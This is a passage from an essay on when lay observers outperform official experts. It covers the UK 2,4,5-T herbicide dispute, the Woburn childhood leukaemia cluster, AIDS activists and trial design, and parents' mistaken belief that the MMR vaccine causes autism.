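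Part of this exchange was about preferences. One MP asked why the committee assumed a chemical was safe until someone proved it dangerous, and another asked why the government would not suspend the use of this one during the review, since other products did the same job. Two weeks earlier, Wiggin had said that the alternatives worked in some circumstances but cost more and were less selective. Science cannot settle how much extra a landowner should pay to avoid an unproven danger to the person spraying.

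Labour MPs also asked the government to put trade union representatives on the committee. Wiggin said he could not conceive that such people would be better qualified than the scientists. He was surely right about toxicology, but the scientists had no special qualification to judge whether sprayers have gloves or what happens when the wind picks up.

The committee, under Professor Robert Kilpatrick, examined the union's cases and published its response, *Further review of the safety for use in the UK*, in December 1980. It concluded from the medical and scientific evidence that people could safely use the herbicide "in the recommended way and for the recommended purposes", the same words as in 1978. It added some suggestions, mostly about pesticides in general. The government accepted the advice.

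In 1982 a scientific committee of the European Commission also found the union's medical evidence too weak to support a ban, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Scientists urge care with 2,4,5-T* (Papers Past). But the committee proposed new restrictions on spraying and thought Britain could halve the amount of dioxin it allowed in 2,4,5-T.

The union's evidence was weak because the illnesses it reported also occur without exposure to the herbicide. A second dossier listed 27 cases of death, cancer, birth deformities, miscarriage and skin disease among people who had been in contact with it, according to a 1984 report, *Move against 2,4,5-T*, also in Papers Past. About one in eight known pregnancies ends in miscarriage, so one would expect about 125 miscarriages among 1,000 pregnancies in farmworkers' families without any herbicide. To tell whether there were more than that, one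 would need to know how many people used the chemical, how many of them fell ill, and how often similar people who never used it fell ill.

The union had no means of collecting such figures, and the ministry was not collecting them. In June 1982 Walker told Parliament that his department did no research into the effects on farmworkers (Hansard, 1982). Testing the workers was also hard. The body gets rid of 2,4,5-T in about five days, while TCDD stays in fat and the liver and leaves so slowly that laboratories of the time would probably not have detected it in urine. According to Hansard for August 1980, doctors also did not know which concentrations in urine went with which symptoms.

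The best contemporary measurements of real spraying supported the committee. Lavy and Mattice (1983) studied crews spraying 2,4,5-T and a related herbicide in ordinary forestry work. They measured the chemicals in the air the workers breathed, on patches worn on their clothes, and in their urine. The workers absorbed some, but far less than the amounts that had poisoned laboratory animals. This was the right kind of study because it measured exposure at work instead of assuming it. It is still limited, because people wearing patches for a scientist may spray more carefully than usual, and a comparison with poisoned animals gives little information about a cancer that might take decades to appear.

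In May 1982 *The Lancet* published a paper by David Coggon and Donald Acheson on a possible link between this family of chemicals and a rare soft-tissue cancer, and Walker asked the committee for a third review. The committee again advised that use could continue. This time, according to Hansard's *Phenoxy Acid Herbicides*, it also recommended studying groups of people who had made or sprayed the chemicals, by tracing past workers and following current ones. Such a study could have tested the union's claims about cancer three years earlier.

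The union never persuaded the committee, but it had some success elsewhere. By March 1981, according to an MP's question in Hansard (1981), a growing number of local authorities had stopped using 2,4,5-T and major unions were refusing to let their members handle it. The MP wondered whether enough users remained for a health study.

The evidence that the dioxin TCDD is harmful is much stronger now than it was in 1980. The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies it as a cause of cancer in humans, largely because of studies of heavily exposed factory workers. This supports the union's general suspicion of the product, but nobody has established that spraying 2,4,5-T, which contained traces of TCDD, caused the miscarriages and illnesses in the dossiers.

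### Leukaemia in Woburn

In the early 1970s, doctors in Woburn diagnosed leukaemia in a boy of three and a half. His family talked to neighbours and learned of two other children with the disease a few blocks away, according to the National Association of Chronic Disease Directors' *Reducing Environmental and Occupational Cancer Risks Toolkit*. His mother, Anne Anderson, came to suspect the water, which townspeople had often complained about. A local clergyman, Bruce Young, asked the state to investigate, according to the Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *A Retrospective Study of Woburn*.

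In 1979 tests found trichloroethylene and other industrial solvents in two of Woburn's eight municipal wells, G and H, and the town closed them. The wells had supplied mainly the eastern part of Woburn since 1964. Between 1969 and 1979 doctors diagnosed leukaemia in twelve Woburn children, six of whom lived in a six-block area that the two wells served directly.

John Truman, a children's blood specialist at Massachusetts General Hospital, had also noticed a pattern. According to the Massachusetts Department of Public Health, he told federal officials that he had treated six children from the same six blocks since 1972, and recommended a study. Milton Kotelchuck, a statistician in the department, had found raised death rates from various cancers in the town's records, so the official data already contained a warning. But death rates for a whole town leave out children who are still alive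 and do not show that half the cases come from a few neighbouring streets, information that the residents and Truman had.

### Were the wells to blame?

The health department's first study, in 1981, confirmed that Woburn had more childhood leukaemia than expected, particularly among boys. The researchers then ran a case-control study, comparing the sick children with similar healthy ones, and found no significant differences. In *Childhood leukemia in Woburn, Massachusetts* the department reported that none of the sick children had been in contact with a hazardous waste site, and that the chemicals in the wells were not known to cause leukaemia. The department could not rule out the water as a factor, especially for families in the east of the town.

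With so few cases, a finding of "no significant differences" means little. Suppose that the water tripled a child's odds of leukaemia and that a quarter of healthy children drank it. Then about half the sick children would have drunk it. A study comparing 12 sick children with 24 healthy ones would typically find that six of the 12 and six of the 24 had drunk the water. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six, so the researchers would report no significant difference, even though the water had caused a third of the cases.

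Harvard researchers Lagakos, Wessen and Zelen used better information about exposure in *An Analysis of Contaminated Well Water and Health Effects in Woburn* (1986). They worked out which parts of the town had received water from wells G and H, and when. Volunteers from the town telephoned thousands of households to ask about pregnancies and children's health. The researchers found that greater access to the water was associated with higher rates of childhood leukaemia, deaths around the time of birth from 1970 onwards, and some birth defects and childhood illnesses, but not miscarriage or low birth weight.

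Critics objected that the interviewers came from a town that already blamed the wells, and that residents who blamed them might remember more illnesses. Selective memory is a serious worry for minor childhood complaints but much less so for leukaemia, because parents don't forget it and hospitals have records. Another objection is that testing a long list of illnesses will produce some associations by chance. The wells also cannot explain every case of leukaemia, since several of the children who had it had no access to water from them.

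By 1986 doctors had diagnosed nine more cases, so the health department did a larger study. It compared 19 children who had leukaemia with 37 who did not, matched for date of birth, sex, race and the dates when they lived in Woburn, and used a computer model of the town's pipes to estimate how much water from the wells had reached each home. *A case-control study of childhood leukemia in Woburn, Massachusetts* (Costas, Knorr and Condon, 2002) reported that children whose mothers could have received the contaminated water during pregnancy had about eight times the odds of leukaemia. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 94.67, so the data were compatible with anything from a slight protective effect to a very large increase in risk. The odds did rise with the amount of contaminated water that could have reached the mother, and this trend was statistically significant. The children's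 own exposure after birth made no difference.

The excess of cases is far more certain than its cause. Woburn had 21 cases over 17 years, when statisticians expected 5.52. Chance would produce a count that high about four times in ten million. That probability overstates the evidence, because people notice clusters after they happen, and among thousands of towns and many diseases some unusual clusters will occur by chance. The last nine cases avoid most of this problem because they appeared in the six years after residents raised the alarm. At the expected rate, there would have been about two cases in that period, and chance would produce nine or more about one time in 5,000.

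After 1986 Woburn's childhood leukaemia rate returned to normal, and there were no new cases for eight years in a row. This is consistent with the water harming children before birth until the town closed the wells, but also with some other cause having gone away. The International Agency for Research on Cancer now classifies trichloroethylene as a cause of cancer in humans, mainly on evidence about kidney cancer, and the evidence on leukaemia is weaker. The wells are a plausible cause of some of the Woburn cases, but the studies are too small to settle the question.

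### Popular epidemiology

Epidemiologists study how diseases are distributed in a population and what causes them. The sociologist Phil Brown coined the term "popular epidemiology" for lay people doing some of this work themselves, by collecting information about illness and possible causes and recruiting scientists to help interpret it. According to a Discover magazine interview with Brown, he used the phrase for Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State where residents assessed their own chemical contamination and challenged the government and the companies they held responsible. Woburn became his main example.

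Popular epidemiology includes investigating a suspected harm as well as noticing it. The Andersons and their neighbours counted cases and guessed at a cause, then townspeople pressed officials to investigate and worked on the Harvard survey. Professional scientists supplied the statistics, the chemical analysis and the model of the pipes. According to Brown, neither group could have done the work alone.

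*Popular Epidemiology and Toxic Waste Contamination* (Brown, 1992) compares how lay people and professionals decide what to believe. Scientists try to avoid reporting a danger that isn't there, so they ask for strong statistical evidence before they accept a link between contamination and illness. Parents in a contaminated town are more afraid of missing a real danger. Both are reasonable ways to treat uncertain evidence, and the choice between them depends partly on who is harmed by each mistake. If the town closes a harmless well, it has to buy water elsewhere, but if it keeps a harmful one open, more children fall ill.

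The glossary entry *Popular epidemiology* (2013), by EnvJustice, a project on environmental conflicts, warns that companies and governments will exaggerate uncertainty to avoid liability. It proposes that those who make and distribute toxic waste should have to prove that it is safe. People can accept this proposal without believing that the wells caused leukaemia, because it concerns what to do while the facts remain uncertain. Residents have interests too, since parents want to know why their child fell ill and families who sue a company need to show a cause. Somebody without a stake in the answer should therefore check their findings, as the health department and Harvard did in Woburn.

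### When outsiders can see a harm

The Woburn residents got their studies while the farmworkers mostly did not, partly because childhood leukaemia is rare. Three cases within a few blocks looked strange even to a family with no training in statistics, and officials could quickly confirm that the number was unusually high. Miscarriages and skin complaints are common, so neither a farmworker who knew of several nor the committee could tell whether there were more than usual. Of the Bangladeshi farmers surveyed about herbicides, 72.7% said the sprays did not harm their health. Farmers can reliably report a headache after spraying, but not a slightly higher chance of cancer in twenty years.

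The farmworkers' knowledge of spraying conditions could be checked without medical proof. If a union member said that his employer supplied no gloves, an inspector could visit the farm and look, just as an assessor could check the order records in the imaginary case of the DNA firm. A few such visits would not show how common the problem was, but they would show whether the committee could safely assume that it did not exist. Both sides presented the dispute as one about illness, which made this kind of evidence easier to overlook. The committee could have rejected every case in the dossier and still agreed that its own condition was unrealistic.

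Noticing a harm depends on someone being close enough to several victims to see what they have in common. That person may be a neighbour, a doctor or, with some AI incidents, a user outside the company. Woburn's twelve sick children lived in one town, half of them within a few streets of each other. If their families had lived in twelve different towns, each would have known of only one sick child and had no reason to ask about the water.

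## AIDS activists and the design of drug trials

Many people with AIDS in San Francisco and New York belonged to gay communities that already had their own newspapers, political organisations and doctors, so they could easily compare experiences. In the mid-1980s some of them began to study and criticise how American researchers tested AIDS drugs. Within a few years they had seats on the committees that ran the tests.

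The sociologist Steven Epstein interviewed activists, researchers and officials. His paper *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) explains how activists with no scientific training got researchers to listen to them, and his book *Impure Science* (1996) follows the arguments over AIDS drugs in more detail. The activists were largely right about how patients behave in trials, but they were less reliable on how to run a good trial, and many later changed their minds about that.

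### The trial of AZT

AZT, an abandoned cancer drug, had worked against HIV in the test tube, and in early 1986 its maker, Burroughs Wellcome, began a trial in patients. Researchers randomly assigned 145 people to AZT and 137 to a placebo, which made the two groups alike on average, and neither the patients nor the investigators knew who was getting what. The researchers could therefore attribute a clear difference in deaths to the drug. By September, 19 patients on the placebo had died and only one on AZT. The trial's monitoring board concluded that keeping anyone on the placebo would be unethical, and the trial ended early. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AZT in March 1987.

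The researchers regarded the AZT trial as an experiment, but for many patients it was the only way to get the drug. The trial could succeed only if enough people in the placebo group died, and its rules forbade participants to take other medication. Mathilde Krim, a cancer researcher who co-chaired a foundation for AIDS research, called it "an insult to morality". Some patients pooled their pills with other participants to lower the risk of taking only placebo. In Miami, patients opened the capsules and found that AZT tasted bitter and the placebo sweet. The drug company made the placebo bitter too, but then patients in Miami and San Francisco reportedly took their pills to local chemists for analysis.

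A dying person's wish to avoid a placebo is a preference, but the number of participants who act on it is a fact that researchers need to interpret their results. Suppose 20% of patients die without a drug and 10% die with it. If half the participants pool their pills, so that each of them takes about half a dose, and half a dose works half as well, 17.5% of the placebo group and 12.5% of the treated group will die. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to five, so researchers need about four times as many patients to detect it.

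Cheating seems to have done little damage to the AZT trial itself. Blood tests found that few people in the placebo group had taken AZT, and sharing pills makes an effective drug look weaker, so it cannot explain why 19 people died on placebo and one on AZT. But the farmworkers' objection over 2,4,5-T applies to trials in general, because a trial's statistics are right only for patients who follow the rules.

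But the researchers had good reasons for using a placebo. Douglas Richman, a virologist who worked on AZT, listed three antiviral treatments that some doctors had believed in until placebo-controlled trials showed they did more harm than the placebo. He also thought that without a placebo group, researchers would probably have discarded AZT, because it was toxic and made no difference to infections in the first six weeks. Krim suggested comparing treated patients with the medical records of earlier ones. But doctors were getting better at preventing the infections that killed people with AIDS, so patients on a useless drug might still have outlived those in the records.

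### Learning virology and statistics

In May 1986, John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, wrote that relying solely on official institutions for information was "a form of group suicide". ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, started in New York the following year and soon had a committee on treatment and data. Mark Harrington, one of the committee's leaders, had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts when he joined. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for members. In San Francisco, Brenda Lein took home a foot-high stack of papers about a single treatment and understood nothing until she had read it about ten times.

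Activists often started with the rules of a trial that patients could join. From there they learned how the drug acts, how HIV copies itself, how the immune system fails, and enough statistics to argue about the trial's design. They went to scientific conferences and asked sympathetic doctors and scientists for help. Their first efforts could be poor. Richman recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first talk to the researchers, but added that Harrington had become "a very sophisticated important contributor". Anthony Fauci, who directed the government institute in charge of AIDS trials, told Epstein that some activists had no idea what they were talking about and that others were more brilliant than some of the scientists.

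Activists got onto the committees through pressure as well as knowledge. Protests at the FDA in 1988 and at the National Institutes of Health, the parent body of Fauci's institute, in 1990 each drew more than 1,000 people. Researchers also needed patients to enrol in trials and follow the rules, and activists could influence both. According to the National Academies' *Clinical Research and Drug Regulation* (1993), a review of how the epidemic changed drug testing, ACT UP circulated a detailed critique of the government's trials at a conference in Montreal in June 1989. Susan Ellenberg, who headed the institute's statistics branch, found merit in some of the activists' proposals and set up a working group in which statisticians, doctors, activists and people with AIDS discussed trial design. In July 1990 Fauci announced that activists would sit on every committee of the AIDS Clinical Trials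 Group, the network that ran the trials.

The article *Virtual diversity* credits this success mainly to technical knowledge, arguing that activists would not have changed established practice if they had been unable to propose a workable trial. Epstein takes a similar view, that protest was necessary but not enough.

### What changed in the trials

At first, activists concentrated on getting drugs to people outside trials. In 1987 the FDA issued rules that let doctors give unlicensed drugs to patients who had a severe or immediately life-threatening disease and no licensed treatment. Activists thought the agency applied these rules too cautiously. They proposed a "parallel track", on which people who could not join a trial would get a drug as soon as early tests suggested it was safe and might work.

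The big test was ddI, a drug similar to AZT. The access programme opened before the main trial and enrolled thousands of patients within months, while the trial attracted significantly fewer than its organisers had projected. Officials built no evaluation into the programme, so its patients added little to what anyone knew about ddI. Patients got the drug sooner, but researchers probably learned less about it. The trial was partly to blame, because its strict entry rules excluded many people with severe disease, who could then get ddI only through the programme. The drug was free, but patients had to pay for laboratory tests and doctors' visits, which shut out nearly all poor people.

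Activists argued that looser entry rules would improve what researchers learned from trials as well as patients' access to drugs. Terry Sutton, an activist, wanted to join a trial of a drug that might stop a viral infection from blinding him. The researchers turned him down because he had already taken another drug for the infection, which they feared would bias the results. Shortly before he died in 1989, he said that his roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for the best trial. According to activists, some trials could not find enough participants, and other patients lied to get in, so rules meant to produce clean data were giving researchers false records.

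Doctors were arguing about this before the activists joined in. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use similar patients and strict rules to get an unambiguous answer, from "pragmatic" ones, which allow for the varied patients and inconsistent treatment of ordinary practice. James learned of the distinction from a book on research ethics and explained it to his readers in 1988. Activists then helped persuade researchers to admit a wider range of patients to trials and let participants take other medicines.

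This improved access and knowledge, since people with AIDS often took ten or more medicines and doctors needed to know how a new drug worked in such patients. It also made it harder to tell which medicine had caused a side effect. The activists were not solely responsible for these changes, because many cancer trials had already made them, and statisticians who moved from cancer to AIDS knew about them. Activists had also argued that trials should include women, drug users and ethnic minorities, but by the early 1990s there was little sign that many people other than gay men were joining.

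Federal trials at first also banned alternative therapies, such as folk remedies and unapproved drugs. Many patients secretly kept using them, and researchers gradually came to tolerate it. Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist, told Epstein that research on patients is always muddy and that the choice is whether to know where the mud is. Researchers who know what patients are taking can allow for it in the analysis, so lifting the ban could make trials more informative even if the remedies did nothing. In the interview *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, Fauci described the old approach to trials as rigid and ill-suited to HIV, and said that "the activists knew it".

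Activists and local doctors also wanted community-based trials, which patients could join through their own doctors. A community physician recalls in the magazine POZ that doctors with many AIDS patients were already using existing drugs to prevent pneumocystis pneumonia, the deadliest of the infections that follow HIV, while medical leaders discouraged the practice. In San Francisco, a network of such doctors, the Community Consortium, compared three doses of inhaled pentamidine for preventing this pneumonia. Every participant got some of the drug, and the FDA licensed it for this use based on the results.

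This was the clearest success, because it improved both knowledge and access. Some clinical investigators thought that preventing this pneumonia had perhaps done more to prolong life than AZT. But much of the credit belongs to the doctors, who had medical training even though they worked outside the research hospitals.

Project Inform, a San Francisco patients' group led by Martin Delaney, ran its own trial of compound Q, a plant extract that patients were already taking. No ethics board oversaw the trial. The FDA stopped it after two participants fell into comas and died, and let it resume only after Delaney applied for permission and formed a review board.

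Trials that measure deaths or illness take years if the participants are still healthy. Some activists and researchers therefore wanted to judge drugs by laboratory markers, especially the number of CD4 cells, immune cells that HIV destroys. Seeking earlier licensing, the Community Consortium petitioned the FDA to release ddI and a related drug, ddC, based on short-term changes in such markers.

Using markers speeds up access to drugs, but it improves knowledge only if the markers predict how patients will fare. A large trial had recently found that two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack led to sudden deaths. Conversely, interferon greatly helped people with a rare inherited immune disease, although laboratory tests of the affected cells showed no improvement. Licensing an AIDS drug based on markers therefore makes sense only if someone keeps counting illnesses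 and deaths afterwards.

### Activists who changed their minds

ACT UP's 1988 handbook on the FDA called it unethical to give a placebo to any group of seriously ill people. By the mid-1990s nearly all treatment activists accepted placebos where no effective treatment existed, and many called their earlier position naive.

As hopes of a quick cure faded and researchers disputed the benefits of AZT and similar drugs, leading activists, particularly on the East Coast, began to want stricter trials and harder data. In 1992 the activist Rebecca Smith and four co-authors, among them the statisticians Paul Meier and Richard Peto, published the article "Time for some really large, simple, randomized trials in HIV disease". Large trials are needed to detect modest benefits. If 20% of patients die without treatment, researchers need about 200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting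 the benefit of a drug that cuts this to 10%. For a drug that cuts it to 18%, they need about 6,000. Such a trial takes longer to fill and may delay access, but patients who rely on small trials may never learn which of their drugs work.

Other activists accused them of conservatism and losing touch with the patients they claimed to speak for. This dispute, along with resentment that white men had better access to officials, helped split activist groups in several cities. In San Francisco, ACT UP divided in 1990, and the new chapter concentrated on treatment. By the late 1990s the other chapter had sided with people who believed that HIV does not cause AIDS and that HIV drugs make people ill.

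Peter Duesberg, a professor at Berkeley, was the best-known scientist to deny that HIV causes AIDS. He blamed recreational drugs, but good evidence had contradicted him by 1993. Epstein describes a study in Vancouver that followed gay men for nearly a decade. All 134 AIDS-defining illnesses it recorded were in men with HIV, although half of the 350 men without HIV reported using psychoactive drugs.

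### Partly expert

The Cumbrian farmers could tell scientists about sheep without learning any radiochemistry. The AIDS activists also had firsthand knowledge, such as why patients deceive their doctors, but that would not have been enough to redesign a trial. The leading activists learned enough to argue with researchers as near equals, and so acquired at least what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. This took years, far longer than the briefings that members of a citizens' panel receive.

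They also had an unusually strong reason to persist, because many had HIV or were losing friends to it. People who tested positive could expect some years of outwardly normal health in which to study and campaign, although illness, death and burnout kept reducing the activists' numbers. Most of the leaders were well-educated, middle-class white men, and their communities included many doctors and scientists who could help.

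Such advantages help, but they may not be essential. *Situating Expertise* examines the Treatment Action Campaign, a mass movement in South Africa whose members helped recruit patients for HIV treatment trials in the poor township of Khayelitsha. With very few resources, they also pioneered ways of helping patients keep to their treatment.

Becoming expert made the American activists less typical of the patients they represented. Roland said that she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists. Epstein reports that the movement divided into "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. The lay experts could correct a trial's design, but a committee that wanted to know why ordinary patients were dropping out might have learned more from the "lay lay" activists.

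In the early 1990s some activists turned to basic research and spent time as observers in immunology laboratories. Epstein doubted that they had the same advantage there as in trial design. A trial depends on what patients do when they go home with the pills, which the activists knew a lot about, but they had no such inside knowledge of how HIV destroys immune cells.

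## Parents and the MMR vaccine, a case where lay observation was wrong

The Cumbrian farmers, the Woburn families and the AIDS activists are well known because they were right about something important. Sociologists wrote about them to show that people without scientific training can know things that scientists miss. Such cases prove that this can happen and help explain how, but they cannot show how often outsiders are right.

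Suppose 1,000 groups of outsiders dispute an official assessment, and 50 of them are right. If researchers write up 20 of those 50 and only one of the other 950, someone who reads all 21 accounts will think that outsiders are right about 95% of the time, when the true figure is 5%. Selection can also work the other way, because some groups are right but never get anyone to investigate. The true share is unknown, and adding one failure to the list will not reveal it, but a failure can show where people go wrong when they draw conclusions from their own experience.

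The best-known failure of lay observation is the belief that the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine causes autism. Many parents saw their child stop talking or responding soon after the injection. What they saw was often real, but the vaccine did not cause it.

### Twelve children

In February 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield, a doctor at a London hospital, and 12 colleagues. It described 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, most of them autistic. For eight of the children, the parents or a doctor linked the start of the symptoms to the MMR vaccine. Wakefield suggested that the vaccine had inflamed the children's intestines, allowing proteins to leak into the blood and inflame the brain.

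The paper was weak even without the misconduct that came to light later. The review *Vaccine Safety* points out that Wakefield and his colleagues did not compare vaccinated with unvaccinated children. The autistic children's bowel symptoms also began after their autism, whereas his theory required them to come first. Twelve cases without a comparison group can justify studying whether a vaccine causes harm, but they are not enough to determine whether it does.

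Another review, *Vaccine Myth-Buster*, reports that Wakefield had also taken money from a law firm connected to the children in the study, and that the lawyer was trying to bring a case against the vaccine's manufacturers. Ten of the 12 co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation in 2004. In 2010 *The Lancet* retracted the whole paper, and Britain's medical regulator struck Wakefield off the register. *The contribution of environmental exposure to the etiology of autism spectrum disorder* summarises checks against other records, which showed that three of the 12 children had never been diagnosed with autism, and that doctors had noted concerns about some of them before the vaccination, although the paper described them as developing normally until then.

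Lay people were not the only ones at fault. The parents reported a sequence of events, and a doctor turned it into a theory and published it in a leading medical journal. Belief in the theory has outlasted the paper. About half of surveyed parents of autistic children think vaccines played a role, according to *Autism and Vaccines*, a web page of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

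### Why a coincidence looked like a cause

American children usually get their first dose of MMR at 12 to 15 months, and the first signs of autism often appear at a similar age. Many children will therefore show signs soon after the injection even if the vaccine has no effect on autism.

About 3.2% of American children have autism, according to Dolan (2026), in *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link*, and 92.3% had received MMR by the age of two in 2024, according to Pharmacy Times' *Rates of Missed MMR Vaccination Have Increased Since Pandemic* (2026). If a country with a million births a year had the same rates and the vaccine were harmless, about 32,000 of the children born each year would have autism, and about 29,500 of those would have had the vaccine.

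Suppose, for simplicity, that parents first notice signs of autism at ages spread evenly between 6 and 30 months. The parents of one in 24 vaccinated autistic children will then notice the first signs in the month after the injection, purely by coincidence. That is about 1,200 families a year.

Another 1,200 families will notice the first signs in the month before the injection. They have no reason to blame the vaccine, so they do not call a clinic or a lawyer about it. A doctor known for investigating the vaccine would meet only the families who noticed the signs after the injection, and each year there would be enough of them for a hundred papers of 12 children. Doctors diagnosed autism much less often in the 1990s, but a tenth as many families would still be enough for ten papers a year.

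Parents cannot correct this by comparing notes. About 23 of every 25 children in the country are vaccinated, so in a support group for 25 parents of autistic children, about 23 will have a vaccinated child. To the group, this looks like a strong pattern.

If the vaccine did cause some autism, parents would be no better able to detect the link themselves. Suppose it raised the rate among vaccinated children from 3.2% to 3.5%. The imaginary country would have almost 3,000 extra autistic children a year, a serious harm. But a parent who knows 50 vaccinated children would expect about 1.8 of them to be autistic, compared with 1.6 if the vaccine had no effect. The Woburn families also inferred a cause from a pattern, but their children had a disease rare enough for a few cases to stand out.

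### Comparing children with and without the vaccine

In 1999 British researchers tested the parents' suspicion by studying 498 autistic children. If the vaccine caused autism, children vaccinated later should tend to be diagnosed later, and the loss of skills that some autistic children go through should cluster in the months after the injection. According to a CDC text reprinted by the Association for Science in Autism Treatment (ASAT), the researchers found neither pattern. The children's average age at diagnosis was the same whether they had the vaccine before 18 months, after 18 months or never.

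This study included only autistic children, so it could not show whether vaccinated children were more likely to become autistic. That requires a cohort study, in which researchers follow a large group of children, some vaccinated and some not, and count the diagnoses in each group. Danish researchers did this in 2002 with national registers covering 537,303 children, of whom 440,655 had received MMR, according to CSPI's *Vaccines don’t cause autism. Here’s how we know* (2026). Autism was no more common among the vaccinated children.

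Some critics replied that the vaccine might harm only a small group of vulnerable children, whose cases would not show up in the average. In 2019 another Danish team looked for this effect in a large cohort. *Danish study finds no association between MMR vaccine and autism* (Higgins and Karhade, 2019) reports that the team found no increased risk overall, and none among children who had risk factors for autism. It is harder to test the objection that some children have a vulnerability researchers have not recorded. But that objection no longer rests on what parents saw, because nobody could observe such a vulnerability at home.

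Observational studies can also mislead, because families who vaccinate on time differ from those who don't. A child who sees a doctor regularly is more likely both to get the vaccine on schedule and to be diagnosed with autism, so the vaccine could look harmful when it isn't. Parents who are already worried about their child's development may delay the vaccine, which could make a harmful vaccine look safe.

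A 2026 study by Todd Burstain and two colleagues tried to deal with both problems, using the health records of 2,560,035 American children. The researchers compared children at the same age and followed them forward, to the age of eight at most. According to Centrum.cz's *MMR vakcína před druhým rokem života nezvýšila riziko autismu*, a Czech news report, children who had their first MMR dose before their second birthday had 0.97 times the autism risk of the others, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.03. At the top of that interval, the vaccine would cause about one extra case of autism per 1,000 children.

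The researchers checked their method by running the same analysis on a booster against pneumococcal disease. If children who went to the doctor more often were just getting more diagnoses, this vaccine would look harmful too. The ratio was 1.01. The Czech report describes the booster as one that nobody connects with autism, but the CDC lists the pneumococcal vaccine among those that parents suspect. For people who share the parents' concern, the 1.01 is a poor check on the method, but it is also evidence against that concern.

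### What official bodies say now

Until recently, the CDC told parents that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November 2025, under the health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, it changed its web page. The page now calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research has not ruled out a role for infant vaccines.

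The CDC's new wording sets a standard that no study can meet, and under which nobody could call any food or medicine harmless. Alison Singer, the president of the Autism Science Foundation, told CBS News that researchers cannot show in a study that one thing does not cause another. They can only show that any effect is smaller than a certain size, and for MMR that size is now very small.

The CDC has a better argument about some of the other vaccines. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A blanket statement that vaccines do not cause autism therefore goes further than the direct evidence on that vaccine. The shortage of studies justifies more research but is not evidence of harm. The CDC also concedes that official reviews found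 strong evidence of no association between MMR and autism, but objects that the MMR studies are observational and that many are from countries with different vaccination schedules. Burstain and his colleagues have since answered the point about schedules with American data.

The CDC made further changes to its page on vaccines and autism in July 2026 to win a senator's support for the nominee to run the agency. According to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*, the page now adds that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. It still cites a 2010 study of the hepatitis B vaccine, which the publisher retracted in May because the data did not support its conclusion. Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* that the page also still describes the claim that vaccines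 don't cause autism as unsupported by evidence.

Other official bodies have not followed. The World Health Organization repeated in December 2025 that there is no causal link between vaccines and autism (Expansión, *El movimiento antivacunas en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración*, 2026). On 10 August 2026 President Trump signed an order to reduce childhood vaccinations and publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported a week later that Kennedy's own research project had found no evidence of a link after more than a year.

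Most of the public agrees with the researchers. In a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,904 American adults that August, 68% said it was false that childhood vaccines cause autism, and 13% said it was true. Asked to choose between two statements, 55% preferred the paediatricians' position that studies have found no credible link, and 18% preferred the CDC's new wording, according to International Business Times Australia's *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* (2026). On this question a randomly chosen American is now a better guide than the CDC's web page, although most respondents were presumably trusting their doctors rather than working out the answer themselves.

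Acting on a false alarm can cause harm. The United States has lost its measles-free status and recorded more than 5,400 cases in 2026, according to The Insider's *В США доля привитых от гепатита B младенцев упала до 66%* (2026). When the count stood at 2,465, 6% of patients had needed hospital treatment, according to a statement by researchers at UC Davis Health (2026) urging parents not to refuse vaccines out of fear of autism. Parents also refuse vaccines for other reasons, so fear of autism accounts for an unknown share of these cases.

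### Seeing an event and knowing its cause

Suppose a mother says, "He stopped talking two weeks after the injection, and the injection did it." The first half is an observation. She was there, she knows which words he used to say, and she can look up the date of the injection. A doctor who sees the boy for ten minutes twice a year knows much less about this than she does.

The second half is a claim about what would have happened without the injection. She cannot observe that, because her son was vaccinated. The best substitute is a large group of similar children who were not, and no single family has enough children to provide one. Researchers who had never met her son could therefore know more than she did about whether the vaccine was likely to have harmed him.

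Parents can be mistaken even about the order of events. Early signs of autism may be slight, such as a baby seldom pointing at things, and parents may recognise them only later. The injection has a definite date, so it is easy to count from. Some of the children in Wakefield's paper had shown difficulties before their vaccination, so the reported sequence was wrong for them.

But parents' observations are still valuable. Specialists can reliably diagnose autism by the age of two, but the average age at diagnosis is four to five, according to CIDRAP's *Study finds no link between COVID-19 vaccines and autism*. Parents may see signs of autism for two or three years before those signs appear in any medical record. A doctor who dismisses what a mother says about her son's speech because she is wrong about vaccines may delay his diagnosis.

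### When to trust experience

In *Professional Expertise, Scientific Knowledge, Citizens' Insights and Non-Knowledge* (2025), the social scientist Eva Krick asks when people should rely on knowledge from someone else's personal experience. She thinks it should meet the same four standards as scientific expertise. The speaker should have specialised competence and be reasonably impartial, and the knowledge should be relevant to the problem and not already shared by everybody.

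The mother's observation does well on three of these. She knows her son well, the date he stopped talking matters to anyone investigating the vaccine, and hardly anyone else knows it. Her claim that the vaccine caused his autism is just as relevant but fails on competence, because raising an autistic child does not teach a parent how common autism is among unvaccinated children. Collins and Evans would similarly credit her with expertise about her son but not in epidemiology.

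She is not impartial about either half. She wants an explanation, and some parents in such disputes also want compensation. Krick does not expect individuals to be impartial about things that have happened to them, but suggests that a group can come close to impartiality by combining many viewpoints, so that individual biases even out.

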